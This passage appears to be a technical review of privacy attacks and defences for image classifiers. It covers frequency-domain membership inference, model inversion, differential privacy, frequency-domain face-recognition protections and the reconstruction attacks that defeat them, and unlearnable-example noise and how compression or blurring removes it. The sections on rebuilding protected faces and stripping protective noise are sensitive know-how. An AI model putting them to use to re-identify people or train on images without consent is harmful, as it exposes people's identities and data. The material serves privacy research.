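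Another result conflicts with this description of the attack. When Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki enlarged the images by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, instead of by repeating pixels, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.72. Yet both methods enlarge a single pixel into the same uniform patch, so the scores should have been identical. Their formula for altering the images may explain the discrepancy, because it restores each image to full size before halving it again. With repeated pixels, every halving after the first would then change nothing, and the last image would still have 16×16 distinct blocks, so it is unclear which images produced the AUC of 0.88.

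### Testing one band at a time

In October 2026, the same two researchers published a more careful test and rejected the argument. *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* replaces the halvings with a smooth low-pass filter, whose cutoff falls from 16 cycles per image to 1 in up to eight steps. The confidence threshold and the decay scores use the same images and model outputs, so the comparison is exact.

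The test used two federated ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The normal one correctly classified 97.2% of its training images and 91.7% of test images. The other was deliberately overfit, with only 5,000 training images and no data augmentation, and it correctly classified 100% of its training images and 54.9% of test images. If memorized detail revealed which images were used in training, the effect should have been easiest to see in the second network.

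| Network | Attack | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Confidence threshold | 0.537 | 0.9% |
| Normal | Best decay score | 0.513 | 1.0% |
| Overfit | Confidence threshold | 0.943 | 2.1% |
| Overfit | Best decay score | 0.735 | 6.5% |

The threshold had the higher AUC on both networks. On the normal network, dividing the total loss of confidence by the initial confidence gave an AUC of 0.500, which is no better than guessing. The decay therefore seems to contain no membership information on that network beyond what the initial confidence provides. Other ways of removing detail, including the original attack's pixel averaging, also did worse than the threshold on the normal network.

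To check that they had not chosen a poor score, the researchers tried 1,206 candidate scores based on quantities such as the entropy of the model's output and the number of steps before the predicted class changed. They selected the best candidate on half of the images and tested it on the other half. On the overfit network, it had an AUC of 0.941, just below the threshold's 0.943. A formula fitted to all the measurements, using the true memberships of the first half, reached 0.937.

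The search on the normal network was less conclusive. The best candidate had an AUC of 0.518 on the half used for selection and 0.563 on the other half, which is above the threshold's AUC of 0.537. The researchers attribute this to chance, because a different candidate scored highest in each training run and the advantage disappeared when they used all the images. With about 500 members and 500 non-members in each half, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

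### Why blurring hides the difference

The table shows how the overfit network's confidence changes as images lose detail. The gap is the members' average confidence minus the non-members' average. The spread, calculated here from the paper's figures, is the typical variation in confidence between images in the same group.

| Filtering step | Gap | Spread | AUC of the remaining confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
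| None | 0.216 | 0.15 | 0.943 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.16 | 0.940 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.19 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.294 | 0.27 | 0.789 |
| 4 | 0.164 | 0.38 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.37 | 0.504 |

By the third step, the gap had grown by 36%, but the spread by more than 80%. Members and non-members were further apart on average but overlapped more, so it was harder to tell which group an image belonged to. The paper suggests that confidence in heavily filtered images depends mostly on colour, which varies far more between images than membership does.

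The growing gap is the opposite of what the fine-detail argument predicts, although *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* describes it as the predicted result. The argument predicts that members lose more confidence than non-members. Members had more confidence to begin with, so a larger loss would have narrowed the gap, but it widened because they lost less.

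The results for individual steps confirm this. When the researchers used the loss of confidence at a single step as the membership score, the three finest bands had AUCs of 0.457, 0.413 and 0.464. These are below 0.5, which means that non-members usually lost more confidence than members. Some middle bands reached 0.628, so members usually lost more there, perhaps because they still had more confidence to lose. Neighbouring bands overlap, so these figures show only roughly where the effect occurs.

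The researchers also made hybrids that kept either the phases or the amplitudes of each image and took the other from one fixed photograph. On the overfit network, the threshold's AUC was 0.943 for the original images, 0.567 for hybrids that kept an image's phases and 0.492 for hybrids that kept its amplitudes. The researchers conclude that membership information is tied to the structure of the image, which phase mostly determines. The difference between the hybrids supports this, but 0.567 is much closer to 0.5, the AUC of guessing, than to 0.943. The results show more clearly that the network's extra confidence in members largely disappears when either the phases or the amplitudes are replaced. The hybrids also look unlike any training image, which alone could lower the AUC.

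### How far the result extends

On the overfit network, the decay score found 6.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, three times as many as the threshold did. The network may therefore lose confidence on a few members in an unusual way that the threshold misses. The estimate is rough because the cutoff depends on only ten of the 1,000 non-members, and a small change in those ten could move it considerably. On the normal network, neither attack did better than guessing at this rate.

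All the images were 32 pixels wide, both networks had the same design, and the participants had similar data. Larger photographs contain finer detail, and vision transformers might respond differently to losing it. The researchers also did not repeat the attack on the original network, where the threshold's AUC was 0.75, between the values for the two new networks. It therefore remains possible that the decay score beats the threshold only at intermediate levels of overfitting. But the later test includes much stronger controls, and the telescoped formula gives no reason to expect such an exception.

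Image generators provide further evidence that fine detail can interfere with membership inference. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective*, studied attacks that measure how accurately a diffusion model reconstructs an image and treat a small error as a sign of membership. Highly detailed images tend to have larger errors, so these attacks often mistake detailed members for non-members and plain non-members for members. Lian and colleagues reduced the high frequencies to a fifth of their strength before measuring the error. On a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 2,500 photographs, this raised the AUC of the simplest attack from 0.879 to 0.983, and the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate from 4.8% to 42.0%. The filter had only a modest effect on the original Stable Diffusion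 models, where the attacks already performed poorly.

### Overfitting and leakage

Overfitting is a better predictor than frequency sensitivity of how much a classifier leaks about its training images. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in three ways and attacked each with LiRA, using 256 models per setting. The stronger measures against overfitting included more varied data augmentation and randomly switching off some neurons during training.

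| Training | Test accuracy | Test loss divided by training loss | AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 93.6% | 71.0 | 0.765 | 10.3% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 0.658 | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained network | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.566 | 0.5% |

The leak shrank as accuracy rose, so protecting the training images did not require a less accurate classifier. The pretrained network also had a different design, which may explain part of its advantage. The basic network's training and test accuracies differed by 6 percentage points, but its test loss was 71 times its training loss, so comparing accuracies alone would have missed much of the problem.

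A simple confidence threshold had an AUC of 0.60 on the basic network, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified only about 0.1% of the training images, the same as guessing. This makes it a weak baseline for the decay scores at the error rates that matter most for individuals.

Reducing overfitting doesn't remove the risk entirely, because models that generalize well can still leak a small part of their training data (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, 2025).

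### Adversarially trained classifiers

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six methods of training robust networks, and all six increased the leak. If dependence on fine detail caused the leak, adversarial training should have reduced it, because adversarially trained networks respond less to fine detail. On CIFAR-10, a confidence threshold correctly separated training images from other images 57.4% of the time for an ordinary network and 74.9% for an adversarially trained one. Measuring confidence on adversarially perturbed copies of the images raised the second figure to 75.7%.

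Adversarial training makes a network's predictions stable around its training images, but this stability carries over only partly to new images. Under attack, one adversarially trained network classified 96% of its training images correctly but only 47% of test images. It had fitted a small region around each training image as well as the image itself, which increased that image's influence on the network.

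*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison using LiRA. It included TRADES, which penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and AWP, which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results.

| Training | Training accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
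|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Standard adversarial training | 99.2% | 38.8% | 23.8% |
| TRADES | 96.2% | 45.2% | 17.9% |
| AWP | 93.2% | 45.9% | 10.6% |
| TRADES with AWP | 91.9% | 48.8% | 12.4% |

Standard adversarial training almost tripled the share of training images identified. But the more robust methods leaked less, so robustness itself doesn't seem to be the cause. They also fitted their training images less closely, which again suggests that overfitting is the cause. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) likewise attributes the greater vulnerability of robust models to overfitting.

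### Reconstructing faces

Training data can also leak through model inversion, in which an attacker with full access to a classifier tries to generate a picture that represents one of its classes, such as a person's face. Brittle features seem to protect against this attack. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, trained face-recognition networks to respond more to adversarial perturbations, the reverse of adversarial training. The share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%. The likely reason is that a network can identify a person from brittle features that don't describe a recognizable face.

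Model inversion doesn't require the network to memorize particular photographs. Torp and colleagues trained one network on images with 97.8% of their pixels deleted, and reconstruction still succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete images. Conversely, reconstruction failed on networks that had memorized randomly assigned labels. Because model inversion recovers a person's general appearance, these results do not directly apply to membership inference.

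Low reconstruction rates can also result from a weak attack. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed the attack's loss function and learning rate, and its success against one leading defence rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. The measured rate also depends on the classifier used to identify the people in the reconstructions. For the same reconstructions from an adversarially trained network, an ordinary classifier recognized the right person 43.0% of the time and an adversarially trained one 90.1%. After both corrections, leakage followed adversarial robustness fairly closely across 13 kinds of training. The experiments covered only face recognition, but they contradict the idea that making a classifier less brittle necessarily makes its training data safer.

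### What differential privacy does instead

Differential privacy limits the influence of every training image, whatever feature or frequency the network might use to memorize it. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one image, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

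In this formula, ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the perturbation limit of an adversarial attack, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. The definition limits every membership attack on a single image:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of the training images, plus δ, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The LiRA attack identified 10.3% at the same rate on the basic CIFAR-10 network.

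The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates how each training image would change the network's parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. This prevents any one image from leaving a clear trace. Jebreel and colleagues say that DP-SGD lowers accuracy and requires much more computation, and that these drawbacks have limited its use.

Networks trained this way also tend to be less robust to adversarial perturbations, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025). The method is difficult to combine with adversarial training, which uses several altered copies of each image, because every copy counts towards that image's privacy budget.

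A low-pass filter inside the network, such as anti-aliasing, has no comparable guarantee. *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* does not test this defence, but it finds little usable membership information in the finest frequency bands, so it gives no reason to expect the defence to work.

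## Hiding images from people or from networks

Differential privacy changes how a model trains. Other privacy methods change the images, trying to exploit differences between what people see and what networks respond to. Some produce images that people can't recognize but networks can still classify. Others produce images that look normal to people but that networks can't identify or learn from.

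Protecting a picture can mean hiding its appearance, hiding the identity of the person in it, or preventing its use as training data, and a method that does one may not do the others. A face recognition service has to identify the user, so protection can at most hide the user's appearance from it. People post photographs on social media for others to see, so protection there has to leave the appearance intact.

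### Face recognition without the coarse channels

Large face recognition networks usually run on a company's server, so a phone has to send the face there. Frequency-domain methods try to let the server recognize the face without seeing it. Mi, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DuetFace*, use the following steps:

1. The phone crops the face to 112×112 pixels and separates it into one brightness component and two colour components.
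2. It enlarges the image eightfold and cuts it into blocks of 8×8 pixels, so each block covers one original pixel.
3. It applies the discrete cosine transform to each block, which gives 64 coefficients, from the block's average to its finest pattern.
4. It collects the coefficients with the same position in every block into a channel, a 112×112 map that still has the layout of the face.
5. It withholds the ten strongest channels of each component, which are mostly the lowest-frequency ones, and sends the other 54.

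The remaining channels contain less than 10% of the image's total strength, and a picture rebuilt from them shows almost nothing. The server's network learns to recognize faces from these channels. A small network on the phone processes the withheld channels and sends the server rough maps of where the facial features are.

In *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition with Learnable Privacy Budgets in Frequency Domain*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2022) remove only the channel of block averages, which contains 91.6% of the strength, and add random noise to the rest. During training, the system learns to add less noise to the coefficients that matter most for recognition. Later papers call this method DCTDP.

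*Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Random Frequency Components* (Mi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes PartialFace, which sends much less. It drops the ten strongest channels, divides the other 54 into six groups of nine, and sends one randomly chosen group with its channels in one of six orders. The network trains on all the groups, so it can recognize a face from any of them.

The table compares the three methods with an unprotected network. LFW and CFP-FP measure how often a network correctly judges whether two photographs show the same person, with CFP-FP pairing frontal views with profiles. The IJB-C figure is the share of matching pairs the network accepts when it also accepts one in 10,000 non-matching pairs.

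| Method | LFW | CFP-FP | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 99.77% | 98.30% | 95.60% |
| DCTDP | 99.77% | 96.97% | 94.43% |
| DuetFace | 99.82% | 97.79% | 95.30% |
| PartialFace | 99.80% | 97.63% | 94.93% |

The methods therefore lose little accuracy. Random selection is important for PartialFace. In a test with a smaller network, accuracy on IJB-C was 90.4% without protection and 88.5% with randomly chosen groups. Always using the same group gave 80.7%, averaged over the six groups.

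### Rebuilding the faces

An attacker who can run the protection procedure can apply it to a public collection of faces and train a network to turn the results back into the originals. DuetFace tested this attack in 2022, and a standard face recognition network judged the rebuilt faces correctly only 52% to 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A year later, PartialFace, a paper by several of the same researchers, tested a stronger attack. Accuracy on the rebuilt faces was 96.5% for DuetFace, 79.6% for DCTDP and 65.4% for PartialFace.

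PartialFace's advantage did not last either. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *FaceLinkGen* that earlier attacks had failed because their networks were poorly trained. They added a normalization step and used a better training algorithm, then submitted the rebuilt faces to Face++, a commercial face recognition service. The table shows how often Face++, at its strictest setting, accepted a rebuilt face as the original person. It includes two newer methods, MinusFace (2024) and DecoyFace (2026).

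| Protection | Rebuilding, earlier training | Rebuilding, better training | Attack through identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartialFace | 0.8% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| MinusFace | 0.0% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| DecoyFace | Not tested | 1.4% | 81.0% |

The enlargement step helps explain why removing coarse channels from DuetFace protects so little. Enlargement adds no information, so the values in a block are only blends of one original pixel and its neighbours. The block's average is nearly the original pixel, and the other coefficients describe how brightness changes towards the neighbours. In a row of pixels with brightness 10, 20, 40 and 40, for example, the differences are +10, +20 and 0, and adding them up restores the row except for its overall brightness.

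"Low-frequency" in these methods therefore refers to variation within a single original pixel, not to cycles per image. A wave of 8 cycles across the face, which is coarse enough to help show the layout of the eyes and mouth, keeps 87% of its amplitude in the difference between the pixels on either side of each point. The channels also repeat one another. If the enlarged pixels are centred on the original ones, the first and third horizontal channels contain the same map, but the third is about a tenth as strong. Dropping a strong channel can thus leave a weak copy that a network can amplify.

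DCTDP also adds noise, which Ji and colleagues say gives a theoretical privacy guarantee. However, their budget of ε = 0.5 is an average per coefficient, so the total for 112×112×189 coefficients is about 1.2 million. The guarantee multiplies this total by the distance between two images, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even for two faces 0.01 apart, it allows one to be about e^11,850 times as likely as the other to produce the transmitted data, which is no practical limit.

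*LDP-Slicing* (2026) uses far smaller budgets. Its protected faces remained highly distorted after a reconstruction attack even with a total budget of 58, while the same attack rebuilt nearly identifiable faces from DCTDP. Its face recognition tests used a total budget of 20, which still gives a weak formal guarantee because e^20 is about 485 million. The main evidence for this method is therefore its resistance to the attacks tested so far.

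### Why recognition gives the face away

*DecoyFace* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) protects a network's internal activations instead of cosine coefficients. It identifies the part of the activations that matters most for rebuilding a face, replaces it with the corresponding part of another person's activations, and keeps only a small share of the rest. An attacker who tries to rebuild the picture then gets a convincing face of the wrong person.

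In their test on LFW, an independent network recognized the original person in 2.9% of faces rebuilt from DecoyFace, compared with 100% for DuetFace and DCTDP, 84% for MinusFace and 96% for FracFace, a method from 2025. These percentages count only the attempts that produced a detectable face. Only 60% of the FracFace attempts produced one, so the attack exposed about 58% of all FracFace pictures.

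Guo and colleagues defeated DecoyFace without trying to rebuild the original photograph. Face recognition networks convert each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for different pictures of the same person. They trained a network to take the protected data and calculate the embedding that a standard network would give the original face. An image generator then drew a new face from this embedding. Face++ accepted 81.0% of the new faces as the original person, and Amazon's service accepted 74.9%. DecoyFace's code was not public, so Guo and colleagues had to recreate it, but their version leaked about as little as the original under the older attack.

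The embeddings that protected systems store are also vulnerable. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, translated them into the format used by an image generator and tested the resulting faces on four recognition networks. The average success rate was 83.9% for PartialFace, 84.4% for DCTDP and 67.6% for MinusFace. For two unprotected systems it was 83.7% and 77.2%, so PartialFace and DCTDP offered no advantage. The test was fairly lenient, because its threshold would accept 1% of comparisons between different people as matches. Even so, the results contradict the claim in the PartialFace paper that recovery from embeddings poses no effective threat.

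If a server can recognize a person without a secret key held by the user, the data it receives must identify that person, and current generators can draw a recognizable face from identity information alone. The methods may still hide the particular photograph, including its background and the person's expression, but not what the person looks like. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data, offers stronger protection but is much slower.

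The opposite approach is to keep a face recognizable to friends but not to face search engines. Guo and colleagues tested four such methods by searching for 192 people in a gallery of about 107,700 pictures, with either the search picture or its match protected. An ordinary network ranked the right person first in 0.5% to 3.6% of searches. After training on 2,048 pictures and their protected versions, the network did so in 48% to 90%. The protected pictures still contained identifying information that the ordinary network had not learned to use.

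### Blurred and pixelated faces

Blurring and pixelation remove fine detail, which is roughly the reverse of what frequency-domain face recognition is designed to do. Pixelation replaces each square of pixels with its average. If a face is 112 pixels wide and the squares are 8 pixels wide, the result is a 14×14 grid of squares, with no true detail above 7 cycles across the face.

Pixelating a face can make it unrecognizable to people and to ordinary networks, but an attacker can train a network on faces pixelated in the same way. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov did so in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), and their networks could identify people in pixelated and blurred pictures.

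The attacker only needs to decide which of a set of known people best fits the pixelated face, which doesn't require restoring the missing detail. Twenty independent light-or-dark differences could distinguish a million people, and the face has 196 blocks. Identification is harder in practice because neighbouring blocks are not independent, and lighting and pose change them. It is easiest when the attacker has a short list of candidates and several photographs of each.

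Covering a face with a solid colour removes this information, although clothing or surroundings may still identify the person. Blurring is more useful for making bystanders less conspicuous in a dataset, and it reduces accuracy only slightly when the classes are not people. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) found that obscuring the faces in ImageNet lowered classification accuracy by at most 1%.

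### Pictures that networks cannot learn from

Someone who publishes a photograph may accept that people and networks can recognize it but object to its use as training data. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, add noise that makes a picture nearly useless for training. An adversarial perturbation raises a network's loss, whereas this noise lowers it:

min over θ of E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

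The program trains a network for a few steps, adjusts the noise to reduce the network's errors, and repeats this until almost none remain. No pixel value changes by more than 8/255. A network that later trains on the pictures can reach a low loss by using the noise, so it learns little about the objects.

The noise can be different for each picture or the same for every picture in a class. On CIFAR-10, separate noise for each picture reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary test images from 94.8% to 19.9%, and shared noise reduced it to 16.4%. On 100 ImageNet classes, shared noise reduced accuracy from 76.5% to 2.7%.

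Noise shared by many images is a brittle feature that a network can easily detect. Suppose the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. A pattern that changes each of the 3,072 values by 8/255 has an L2 size of 1.74, about seven times the images' standard deviation along that pattern. A network could therefore detect it almost perfectly, although each pixel hardly changes. In real photographs, fine patterns vary less than coarse ones, so fine noise would stand out even more.

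The noise can also be made without a network. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) prevented useful learning with artificial patterns that a linear classifier could separate by class. This supports the explanation that unlearnable images work by giving the network a shortcut.

The protection depends on how many people use it. When Huang and colleagues protected 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the classifier still reached 86.9% accuracy, because the other 20% alone were enough to reach 84.3%. The protected images added little, as their owners would want, but they didn't stop the classifier from learning from the rest.

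Huang and colleagues made the face pictures of 50 people unlearnable in a training set of 10,575 people. The trained network named these 50 people correctly in only 16% of new photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from the pictures of the other 10,525. Unlearnable pictures therefore offer little protection against a search engine that compares faces instead of learning a class for each person.

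### Removing the protective noise

Anyone collecting the pictures can process them before training. If the noise is a wave of 12 cycles across a 32-pixel image, a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel leaves 6% of its amplitude. Careful downsampling to 16 pixels removes nearly all of it, because the smaller image can represent at most 8 cycles. The loss of real detail is tolerable, since networks trained on low-pass CIFAR-10 images classify ordinary images almost as well as normally trained networks do.

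JPEG compression also weakens fine detail. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested simple compression against 12 kinds of protective noise and restored average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.7%. JPEG worked against high-frequency noise, and conversion to greyscale removed low-frequency noise. For example, a class-specific tint, which a blur would leave intact, might add 8 brightness steps to red and subtract 4 from green. Greyscale conversion gives red a weight of about 0.3 and green about 0.59, so the two changes almost cancel.

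Adversarial training, which discourages models from using brittle features, is another way around the protection. In a test by Huang and colleagues, it raised accuracy to about 79%, whereas the best of four kinds of data augmentation reached 58.5%. To counter this, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced noise designed to keep the loss low even during adversarial training.

In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026), JPEG compression raised the accuracy of networks trained on protected CIFAR-10 pictures by an average of 38% across four methods. Including a smooth approximation of JPEG in the noise calculation made the protection much more resistant to compression. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective perturbations, cites recent work on noise that resists data augmentation, but also a 2026 paper on how pretraining makes unlearnable pictures vulnerable.

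The person collecting the pictures has a lasting advantage over their owner. The owner has to choose the noise before publishing a picture and can't change copies already downloaded. The collector can try several kinds of compression or wait for a better removal method. Unlearnable noise can make unauthorized training more expensive or less accurate, but as of 2026 does not reliably prevent it.

### Do people use low frequencies and networks high ones?

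The PartialFace paper assumes that people mostly perceive low frequencies, while networks base their predictions mainly on high ones. It cites experiments on high-frequency components by Wang, Wu and colleagues, but these showed only that networks can use fine detail. The DuetFace paper, from a year earlier, cites research for the opposite view, that low-frequency channels mainly determine recognition. It presents success with the other channels as a surprise.

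DuetFace's results show that networks can recognize faces from either set of channels. Without the maps from the phone, the server's network scored 99.70% on LFW using the 54 weaker channels of each component. The phone's network scored 99.48% using only the ten strongest, although it had less than a tenth as many parameters. On CFP-FP, they scored 95.9% and 93.9% respectively. The identification of pixelated faces also suggests that both sets contain information about identity.

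The assumption about people is also too simple, because in the noise-masking experiments they relied on a middle band of frequencies rather than the lowest ones. The frequency-domain methods choose which channels to withhold based on how strong the channels are, and the remaining picture is hard to see largely because its contrast is low. Software can increase the contrast, and a network can learn to do the same.

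Networks are better than people at detecting faint patterns, whether fine or coarse. A class-specific tint can be too weak for a person to notice but strong enough to stop a network from learning what the picture shows.
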